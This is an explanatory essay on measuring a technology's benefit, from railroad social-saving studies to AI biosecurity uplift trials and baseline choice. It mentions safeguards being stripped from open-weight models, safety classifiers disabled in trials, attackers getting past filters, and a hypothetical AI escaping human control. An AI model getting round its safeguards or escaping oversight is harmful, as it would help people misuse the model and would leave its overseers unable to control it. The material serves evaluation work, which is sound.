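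To find the shipping costs, they built a digital map of railroads, canals, rivers, lakes and wagon routes, and computed the cheapest route between every pair of counties, about five million calculations. They set rates of 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 by water and 23.1 by wagon. At those rates, a route's cost depends mostly on how far the goods must travel by wagon.

They then compared changes in market access between 1870 and 1890 with changes in the value of farmland. They chose land because, unlike workers and capital, it cannot leave a badly connected county, so differences in access should show up in its price. When a county's market access rose by 1% more than its neighbours', its land value rose by about 1.1% more. Railroad companies may have built lines in places that were about to prosper anyway, but the result is similar when Donaldson and Hornbeck consider only changes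 in access that come from distant parts of the network.

Finally, they removed all the railroads from the map of 1890 and recalculated. Farmland lost 63.5% of its value. The country's farmland earned about $642 million a year, so the annual loss was about $408 million, or 3.4% of GNP. Better country roads would have offset about 20% of that loss. In the 2016 journal version, the loss is 3.2% of GNP. Neither figure includes gains in manufacturing or gains to consumers.

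### Factories that were too small

In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) apply market access to manufacturing and drop the assumption that markets work perfectly. In a perfect market, a factory hires workers and buys materials until the last dollar spent brings in one dollar. If it then shrinks a little, society loses almost nothing, because the workers and materials are worth as much elsewhere. But a factory that cannot borrow, or that keeps output low to charge higher prices, stops while another dollar of inputs would still bring in more than a dollar, so anything that makes such factories grow is worth more than its direct saving.

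Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate this gap from census records. On average, manufacturers in a county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. Assuming constant returns to scale, Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer that, at the margin, inputs typically brought in a fifth to a third more than they cost. The gaps were often smaller in places with more nationally chartered banks, which fits the idea that a shortage of credit caused some of them. But any cost the census missed would also look like a gap, so the estimates could be too high.

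Their measure of a county's productivity is its total revenue minus its total costs, rather than the usual ratio of output to inputs. The Becker Friedman Institute illustrates the difference with two employees. Amy nets her employer 10 units from a minute's work and Sally nets 60 from an afternoon's, so Amy is more productive per minute but Sally contributes more in total.

Between 1860 and 1880, counties with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in market access had about 19% more growth in revenue, about 16 to 20% more in spending on each type of input, and 20% more in productivity. They did not become noticeably more efficient. If a county has revenue of $100 and costs of $80, and both grow by 20%, its surplus grows from $20 to $24. Fogel's method does not count the extra $4, because in a perfect market there would be no such surplus.

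Hornbeck and Rotemberg got a national figure by putting these gaps into a model of trade between counties and removing the railroads. The result depends heavily on what they assume about population.

| Assumption about 1890 without railroads | Loss of national productivity |
|---|---|
| The United States has the same number of people | 5.5% |
| People come or leave until workers are as well off as they were with railroads | 27% |

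The 5.5% comes from production moving to places where inputs add less. It excludes the direct cost of more expensive transport, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg add Fogel's 2.7%, which makes the total about three times his. The 27% is much larger because it comes from a scenario in which the United States, without the railroads, would have had fewer people and a smaller economy. That is a reasonable counterfactual, since much nineteenth-century growth depended on immigration. But the scenario assumes that workers are no worse off, and the people who never came are living somewhere else. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to how much worse off people would have been, though it is a good reason to ask whether the railroads made the American economy bigger. The comparison of counties cannot show which national figure is right, because it measures only how some counties grew relative to others.

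Hornbeck and Rotemberg's findings also weaken the claim that a social saving is an upper bound. The saving can be too low whenever an innovation expands other activities that are worth more than they cost. They note that, in principle, an innovation that mainly expanded wasteful activities would be worth less than its social saving.

### The year of the estimate

A social saving applies to one year, and a new technology may be expensive and rare in its early years. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated the social saving from steam engines in 1800 at 0.2% of British GDP and attributed about half of it to James Watt's improvements. Watt's engines then totalled only 12,000 horsepower. Steam later became cheaper, and Britain could not have replaced it all with water power, so it would have had to use wind and animals, which were more expensive. The estimate for 1800 is therefore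 a poor guide to steam's eventual value, just as a frontier AI model's first month of use is a poor guide to its later effects.

The estimated social saving from railways can vary greatly with the year chosen. Crafts's table puts the saving on freight in England and Wales at 4.1% of national income in 1865 and 10.2% in 1890. Different researchers produced the two figures, so part of the increase may come from their methods. Leunig avoided that problem for British rail passengers by estimating the saving himself for every year from 1843 to 1912.

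### Growth accounting

Economists more often measure a technology's contribution by *growth accounting*, which divides a country's growth into parts and assigns each part to a source. For railways, the contribution is

(railway capital's share of national income × growth of railway capital per worker) + (railways' share of output × growth of railway productivity)

Crafts shows that a social saving corresponds to the second term alone. If wages and the cost of capital stay the same, a railway that becomes 50% more productive can cut its price from $1.50 to $1. The saving is half of what customers spend on rail at the new price. If that spending is 4% of national income, the social saving is 2% of national income.

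The first term counts the money invested in track and trains. Fogel left this out because investors could have put the money into something else and earned a normal return. Growth accounting describes where growth came from and does not estimate what people would have done with the resources otherwise. Its figures are therefore usually larger, and they do not measure what a country would have lost without the technology.

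Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán (2023), in *The Growth Contribution of Colonial Indian Railways in Comparative Perspective*, find by this method that railways had raised India's GDP per head by about 14% by 1912, over 60% of its growth since 1860. An earlier estimate of the social saving on Indian freight was 9% of national income in 1900. The true loss from having no railways could be closer to the growth-accounting figure if the capital spent on them would otherwise not have gone to India. British companies built the early lines with a guaranteed return of 5%, and it isn't obvious that they would have invested as much in other Indian projects.

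The two methods can differ even more when a country exports the technology. Measured by growth accounting, information technology contributed 3.8 percentage points a year to Ireland's growth in the late 1990s, but its benefit to Irish users was worth only about 0.4% of GDP a year over a similar period. Ireland made far more of this technology than it bought, and most of the benefit of falling prices went to customers abroad.

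The table lists the main errors in using these methods to estimate the benefit of an innovation.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming people would buy the same amount at the old price | Too high | Estimate the elasticity and calculate consumer surplus |
| Using prices instead of costs | Too high if the old suppliers overcharge, too low if the new ones do | Check profits or estimate marginal costs |
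| Assuming the old technology could expand at the same unit cost | Too low if it would get congested, too high if it would get cheaper | Study its costs at higher volumes |
| Ignoring better quality | Too low | Add the value of time saved and other improvements |
| Assuming perfect markets and constant returns elsewhere | Usually too low | Estimate the effects on other industries |
| Applying an early estimate to later years | Usually too low | Repeat the estimate for several dates |
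| Treating growth accounting as a counterfactual | Usually too high | Subtract what the resources would have earned elsewhere |

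## Choosing the baseline

Fogel's estimate of how much railroads saved on the same freight became more than fifty times as large when he compared them with wagons instead of boats. The estimated effect of an AI model also depends on what it is compared with, and an assessor has at least seven alternatives to choose from.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Who would use it | Information it needs |
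|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | What can people do with the model that they cannot do from memory? | Researchers studying AI as a whole | How well unaided people perform |
| Internet search | What does the model add to what anyone can look up? | Developers and institutes testing for misuse | A comparison group without AI |
| Human experts | Can the model replace a specialist? | Organisations automating a job, and agencies worried about scarce skills spreading | Experts' success rate, price and willingness to help |
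| The world at a fixed date | How much has changed since then? | Governments and regulators tracking total risk | A reconstruction of the tools people had |
| The developer's previous model | What does this upgrade change? | The developer and its testers | The same tests on both models |
| A competitor's model | What would change if this developer alone held back? | A developer deciding how strict to be | The rival model's abilities and safeguards |
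| The best open-weight model | What does the model add to what nobody can withdraw? | Anyone deciding on a release | Tests of the open model with its safeguards removed |

A comparison group with no tools is rarely realistic, and it makes almost any model look powerful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting the comparison group keep search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools, so that the baseline is not artificially low.

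A baseline of internet search without AI is hard to create. In the laboratory trial that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports, the comparison group worked for eight weeks on laptops and phones with firewalls that blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and they could not email anyone for help. A real novice can ask people questions, so this rule may have made the baseline too low. The baseline is too high if the comparison group still gets help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that AI already writes some of what people find online, and that participants may use commercial AI tools at home after a session.

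For a job that software might take over, the baseline is the people or process doing it now. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the difference between the old process and the new one, because the correct answers needed to score either one may arrive late, cost too much or never become known. If the baseline is human experts, assessors should also specify whether those experts have access to AI. Many capability thresholds refer to expert-level work without specifying this, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

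A fixed date can be ambiguous too. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives 2023-level technology as an example of a world without modern AI, while Williams and colleagues give the models available in 2023 as an example of an earlier state of the world. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so these are different baselines. The estimate also depends on whether the assessor resets only AI to the chosen date or everything else as well. An assessor who compares today's world with that of 2021 attributes to AI the effects of other changes, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. A trial run today avoids this by withholding AI from some participants.

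The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to test against, because the developer has both models and can run the same tests on each. The UK's AI Safety Institute made this kind of comparison in 2024 for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a comparison measures only the change from the previous model to the new one.

A competitor's model is much harder to study. Williams and colleagues point out that companies may not share information about their safeguards, and that public reports may exaggerate what a model can do. Even with its own model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had not determined at release whether the model had passed a threshold. A developer can also benefit from errors about a rival. If it overestimates how much the rival's model helps criminals, the baseline is too high and its own model appears to add less risk than it does.

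Anyone can test open-weight models, but the best one changes often, so an assessor has to name the model and the date.

### One model, three verdicts

In this invented example, people attempting a harmful task succeed 2.4% of the time with a new closed model. The table shows how often they would succeed with three alternatives. The last column shows how many people a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

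| Alternative | Success rate | Uplift, as a ratio | Uplift, in percentage points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 1.0% | 2.4 | 1.4 | about 1,300 |
| Best downloadable model | 1.8% | 1.33 | 0.6 | about 9,000 |
| A rival's closed model | 2.2% | 1.09 | 0.2 | about 88,000 |

Suppose the developer's rule is to add safeguards if a model at least doubles the success rate. The new model triggers the rule when the baseline is internet search but not when the baseline is either of the other models, even though the new model and the people are the same in each comparison.

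The choice of baseline changes the verdict only for some thresholds. Any threshold above 1.33 and up to 2.4 gives one verdict when the baseline is internet search and another when it is the downloadable model. None of the three baselines gives an uplift as high as 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect. An assessor can therefore calculate the uplift for every plausible baseline and check whether the threshold falls between the results.

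Close alternatives also make trials impractical. A trial would need about 176,000 volunteers to detect the difference between the model and the rival's, about 66 times as many as it would need to detect the difference between the model and internet search. Few researchers could recruit that many people, so a developer that compares its model with a rival's will probably have to rely on tests of the models alone, which don't measure what people can do with them.

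### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga define a *pre-AI baseline* as one without modern AI. Internet search is the pre-AI baseline in the example. A *post-AI baseline* includes the models already available that increase risk the most, such as the rival's closed model.

The thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 policy illustrate the inconsistency that Chen and Alaga found in developers' safety policies. According to the ailabwatch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the policy measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and help with AI research against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the policy specifies no baseline for cyberattacks.

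Advice about open models can be just as unclear. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, repeats a recommendation to judge the risk of open models relative to closed models or to pre-existing technologies. If the new model in the example were open-weight, its uplift would be 1.09 compared with the rival's closed model and 2.4 compared with internet search.

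The argument for a post-AI baseline is that it isolates what one release changes. If the rival's model stays on the market and everyone would switch to it, withholding the new model lowers the success rate from 2.4% to 2.2%. A developer who used internet search as the baseline would take credit for preventing seven times as much harm as it did by withholding the model. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that such a standard is hard to maintain unless the whole industry adopts it.

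The argument for a fixed pre-AI baseline is that it shows the total change. Potential victims face a 2.4% success rate, whichever company contributed the last 0.2 percentage points. If the three models in the example were released in order of success rate, they raised the rate by factors of 1.8, 1.22 and 1.09. None triggered the rule, although together they more than doubled the rate. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of gradual increase "risk creep" and warns that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for every other developer. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

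Both arguments are sound, but they concern different decisions. A developer who wants to know what a month's delay or an extra filter would achieve needs a post-AI baseline, adjusted for how many people would switch. A threshold for unacceptable risk should use a fixed baseline, because a limit set at twice a rising baseline would permit more harm every year. Developers can calculate risk against both baselines. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which one they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

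A trial can also measure the effect of AI as a whole when readers want to know the effect of one model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a trial in which some novices had several frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while others had only internet search. The difference between the groups measures the combined effect of these models, but not what would happen if one of the three companies withdrew its model.

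### Releases that nobody can reverse

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warn against making this the only comparison, especially for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw. If developers may release an open-weight model whenever it adds little to the previous one, the baseline can only rise. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. Under the doubling rule, five releases in a row could each multiply the success rate by 1.8, raising it from 1% to about 19%, without triggering the rule.

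Justifying an open-weight release by pointing to a closed model is also risky. Suppose a developer publishes the new model's weights because the rival's closed model is almost as helpful to criminals. If the rival later withdraws its model, the next-best alternative becomes the older downloadable one, the uplift rises from 1.09 to 1.33, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights it has published.

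### Whose alternative it is

The success rates in the example are averages, and different people have different alternatives. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four kinds of people who might misuse an open-weight model:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made software and published tricks for getting past safeguards;
- skilled developers, who can retrain a model on a single machine;
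- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build other software around it;
- well-resourced groups, with money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

A well-resourced group might already get a success rate of 2.4% from a modified open-weight model, so the new model would add nothing for that group. A novice who cannot install the open-weight model may have only internet search, and the new model multiplies that person's chance of success by 2.4. An average across the two would overstate the new model's effect for the group and understate it for the novice.

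These groups also affect one another. Tse and colleagues note that most people lack the computing power and expertise to run and retrain the largest models. But a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A novice's next-best alternative can therefore improve suddenly, without any change in the novice's skills.

### Whether people would switch

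Using a rival's model as the baseline assumes that people would turn to it. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a developer could weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without changing the total risk of misuse. People who would misuse the models must know about the rival's, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

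In the example, if only half of these people know about the rival's model and the rest would use internet search, their average success rate without the new model is 1.6%, halfway between 2.2% and 1.0%. The new model's uplift is then 1.5 rather than 1.09. If instead everyone already uses the rival's model, but using both raises the success rate to 3.0%, the new model adds 0.8 percentage points, four times the 0.2-point difference between the two models when each is used alone.

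Over time, people can also improve the alternative. In Fogel's example, Americans without railroads would have dug more canals. Criminals without access to the new model might build better software around an old one, which would raise the baseline, and defenders might also improve, which would lower it. A trial lasting a few weeks does not measure either of these changes.

For some harms, a new model's risk adds to the risk from existing models instead of replacing it. If a model gives dangerous health advice, a competitor's equally bad model reduces its marginal risk only to the extent that the same people would have used the competitor's model. A release that attracts new users adds their accidents to the total. Williams and colleagues also consider an AI system that escapes human control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second model with the same independent chance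 raises the chance of at least one to 1.99%. The second model adds almost its entire absolute risk, so subtracting the first model's risk would be a mistake.

### Whether the alternative's safeguards count

Suppose the rival's model achieves 2.2% only with its safeguards off, and 1.2% in the form customers can use. The downloadable model then helps more than the rival's, so it becomes the next-best alternative, and the new model's uplift is 1.33 rather than 1.09. An assessor should therefore test a closed alternative with its safeguards on, while allowing for people who get past them.

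When the baseline includes a downloadable model, the assessor should estimate the most that a capable, well-funded attacker could get out of it. Tse and colleagues recommend this for open weights because they report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Testing the model only as published would make the baseline too low and exaggerate what a new closed model adds. If the new model is also open-weight, the assessor should remove its safeguards too before testing it.

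Developers of a new closed model may also need to test it with the safeguards off to learn how much protection it needs. They can mislead people if they publish that result as a measure of what the release would add.

### Ratio or difference

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to express uplift as a ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units. They argue that this allows comparisons between tasks with different measures. That argument works better for success rates than for grades. On a scale from 1 to 5, if one group gets a 4 and the other a 2, the ratio is 2. If the same grades are numbered from 0 to 4, the scores become 3 and 1, and the ratio is 3.

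Ratios also cause problems when the baseline success rate is low or high. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model gives people a new ability, and recommend the highest level of scrutiny. But zero successes in a small trial do not show that success is impossible without AI. If none of 20 people succeed, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. If experts already succeed 60% of the time, even a perfect model can multiply their rate by at most 1.67, so the doubling rule could never apply to them.

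The difference is usually the better measure of how much harm follows, as these invented figures show.

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10 | 0.9 points |
| Experts | 20% | 24% | 1.2 | 4 points |

If equal numbers of novices and experts attempt the task, the model adds more than four times as many successes among the experts, even though the ratio is higher for the novices. Assuming that each success does the same damage, novices account for more of the added harm only if they outnumber experts by more than about 4.4 to 1. That is plausible for many crimes, but it can't be determined from the ratio of success rates alone. Publishing the success rates with and without the model lets readers calculate both the ratio and the difference.

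### Stating the baseline completely

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a model sentence for reporting a trial's result. It covers the people and the task, the AI access they had, the size of the effect and its margin of error, the outcome, the counterfactual, the study period, and how far the result applies elsewhere. A claim that does not fit this sentence usually goes beyond the evidence. The following version adds the choices about safeguards and switching:

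> Among [people, with their skills and resources] attempting [task] during [period], [x]% succeeded with [system and version, safeguards on or off] and [y]% with [alternative, version and date, safeguards on or off]. The difference is [x − y] percentage points and the ratio is [x ÷ y], with [margins of error]. The comparison group could use [tools] but not [tools]. Based on [evidence], if the system were not available, probably [a]% of these people would use this alternative, [b]% would use something else and [c]% would give up.

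For the downloadable model in the invented example, with 10,000 people in each group, an assessor might write:

> In October 2026, 2.4% of novices with basic technical training who attempted the task succeeded using the new model with its safeguards off, compared with 1.8% using the best open-weight model available on 1 October 2026 with its safeguards removed. The difference is 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.0) and the ratio is 1.33 (1.10 to 1.61). The open-weight group could also use internet search but no other AI model. In a survey of similar novices, most had already installed an open-weight model, so without the new model about 70% of such people would probably use the open-weight model, 20% would use internet search alone and 10% would give up.

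## Measuring uplift against internet search and human experts

Researchers compare success rates in an *uplift trial*, in which one group has the AI system and the other has only the baseline. Much of the public evidence concerns biology, because governments and AI companies worry that a beginner could learn from a model how to make a biological weapon. In these trials, participants answer questions or work with harmless materials, on tasks that require some of the skills needed to make one.

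### Designing a trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies how much AI helps with biology, ran what was then the largest public laboratory trial of AI uplift. It published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial illustrates most of the choices that researchers have to make.

The participants should resemble the people the assessor is worried about. Active Site wanted beginners, so it accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They were still fairly capable. About 81% were undergraduates, half studied a biological science, and they scored about 115 on a reasoning test with a population average of 100. Real attackers might be less able or more determined.

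A random draw should decide who gets the AI, because if people chose for themselves, the groups could differ in skill or enthusiasm. An independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign 77 of Active Site's participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the draw, so extra training did not give the AI group an advantage.

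The AI group should also have everything the comparison group has. Otherwise the trial measures the effect of swapping one tool for another. Active Site therefore let the AI group search the internet too.

Active Site turned off the models' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, so its trial measures what the models add for someone who gets past the classifiers.

Participants in an uplift study know whether they are using a chatbot or a search engine, so researchers can't disguise the comparison as they can with a placebo in a drug trial. The people who score the results can still work without knowing who had the AI. In Active Site's study, participants labelled their samples with codes, and two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on.

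Researchers should name the main outcome before they start, because when they test several tasks and score each in several ways, one result will often favour the AI by chance. Active Site registered the completion of three core tasks as its main outcome. It lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. At that point, the analysts did not yet know who was in which group.

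Choosing the task is harder. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because AI has little room to help if most of the comparison group succeeds. But when a task is so hard that very few people succeed, a trial needs many participants to detect an improvement. The table shows how many people a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate at the 5% significance level.

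| Success rate without AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | about 200 |
| 20% | about 80 |
| 40% | about 20 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This partly solves the problem, because more people complete at least one segment and the researchers can see where the others got stuck.

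The same design works outside biology. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site's participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. The tasks imitated the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials that do not combine into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions or teacher. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

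The table gives uplift as a ratio of success rates, which researchers call a *risk ratio*.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Cloning DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
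| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant.

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. The main comparison counted everyone randomly assigned to a group, including the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. The result for regular attenders is weaker evidence because people who keep attending may differ from those who stop, and may differ in different ways in the two groups. Active Site also used one-sided tests,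 which check only for a benefit from AI and so detect one more easily than the usual two-sided tests.

### Why the interval is so wide

The main result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters, and also with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. That seems like very little information from 153 people and eight weeks of work. The problem is the number of successes. If a of n people succeed in one group and b of m people in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is approximately

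√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

With 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, the standard error of the log of the risk ratio is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65. Multiplying by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 3.6. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 0.79 by this factor gives an interval from 0.22 to 2.83, close to the 0.24 to 2.62 that Active Site got with a more exact method. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5. For growing cells, where 53 and 42 of the same participants succeeded, the factor is only about 1.3.

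A couple of people can therefore change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

Active Site had expected far more successes, with completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The internet group's actual rate was 6.6%, and at that rate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. Detecting a doubled success rate would have taken about 320 people per group, on the same assumptions as the table of group sizes.

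Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* treats its main result as some evidence against a large effect. That is fair if "large" means tripling the completion rate, but the result provides little evidence about whether AI doubled it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten staff members with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, five with only the internet and five with the internet and OpenAI's o1.

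| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.33 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the success rate with AI is triple the rate without it, but a gap at least that large in AI's favour would appear about a quarter of the time even if AI made no difference. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which raises success in both groups and probably narrows the gap.

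Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should mostly describe how people use AI and where they fail, rather than test for statistical significance. By watching people work, they found that an earlier version of ChatGPT, which took video and audio, kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A developer can use such observations to decide what to change, but can't learn from them whether the success rate doubled, which matters if the developer's policy has a threshold for uplift.

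### Partial progress

Active Site fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model assigns each person a skill level and each task a difficulty. It also assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so the many successes at growing cells help to estimate the effect on tasks where few people succeeded. The estimated risk ratio is 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 for completing the three core tasks (0.69 to 2.35).

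These estimates are more precise than the raw counts and probably a better guide to the size of the effect. However, Active Site chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the precision depends on the assumption that the tasks resemble one another. The figure of 1.42 applies to a hypothetical similar task, not to completing the core sequence, and its interval is consistent with no effect.

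The AI group also got further in tasks that people did not finish. For 21 of the 22 steps Active Site tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. These results aren't independent, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and typically after three attempts rather than four.

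Whether faster progress matters depends on how long an attacker can keep trying. An attacker with a year to work might use the early progress to finish the product, or might get stuck at the same last step as everyone else.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions for completing the core tasks.

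| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, and their implied ratio is almost the same as Active Site's pooled estimate for the core tasks. There were only 17 virologists, so the close match could be luck.

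Between the second week and the last, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think that it helped less.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems a reasonable change, because the trial made a very large effect unlikely but did not rule out a moderate one.

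### Wrong advice

Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people learn by doing and can hardly get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The study was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

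The cloning task starts with deciding which pieces of DNA to combine and how, which people can do entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 of the 77 people requested materials, and Active Site recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures seem to have happened during the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt, and found that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original figures suggest a success rate of 21% for the same practical work.

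So more than half of the people who requested materials went wrong before their practical skill mattered. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have cloned the DNA, or 32% of the AI group. In the internet group, 18% succeeded, so the risk ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This calculation is optimistic, because people who chose the right plan may also have been better at the practical work.

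Rodriguez and colleagues also tested 2026 models and found that they no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written requests much better than the mid-2025 models did. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though perhaps less than the tests suggest, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The forecasters, who answered before this analysis came out, expected only about 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

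### Answering questions at a desk

Trials in which people only answer questions have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests. "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes, and "in silico" means on a computer. Some beginners could use several AI models, and the others only the internet.

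Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six of the eight test sets over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves requires fewer people, but something a person learns with AI may help them on a later question without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems. Most did one problem, either with or without AI.

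Zhang and colleagues report that AI made beginners 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they grow faster than accuracy does. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, and this increase of about 3.4 times is the figure to compare with Active Site's risk ratios. The effect is still large, although beginners with AI were wrong most of the time.

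On questions about solving problems in virology experiments, the average score was 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On questions about working with human pathogens, the average was 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. The exception was a long problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with AI scored 53.4%, which was not a significant difference.

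On three of the four tests with expert scores, beginners with AI did better than experts without it. The virology experts scored 22.2% on their own subject. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners could take up to an hour and a half, so it is unclear how much of the beginners' advantage came from the extra time.

The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. On a test of molecular biology methods, the models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and beginners with AI 25.3%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and some apparently rejected correct ones. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, participants with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone.

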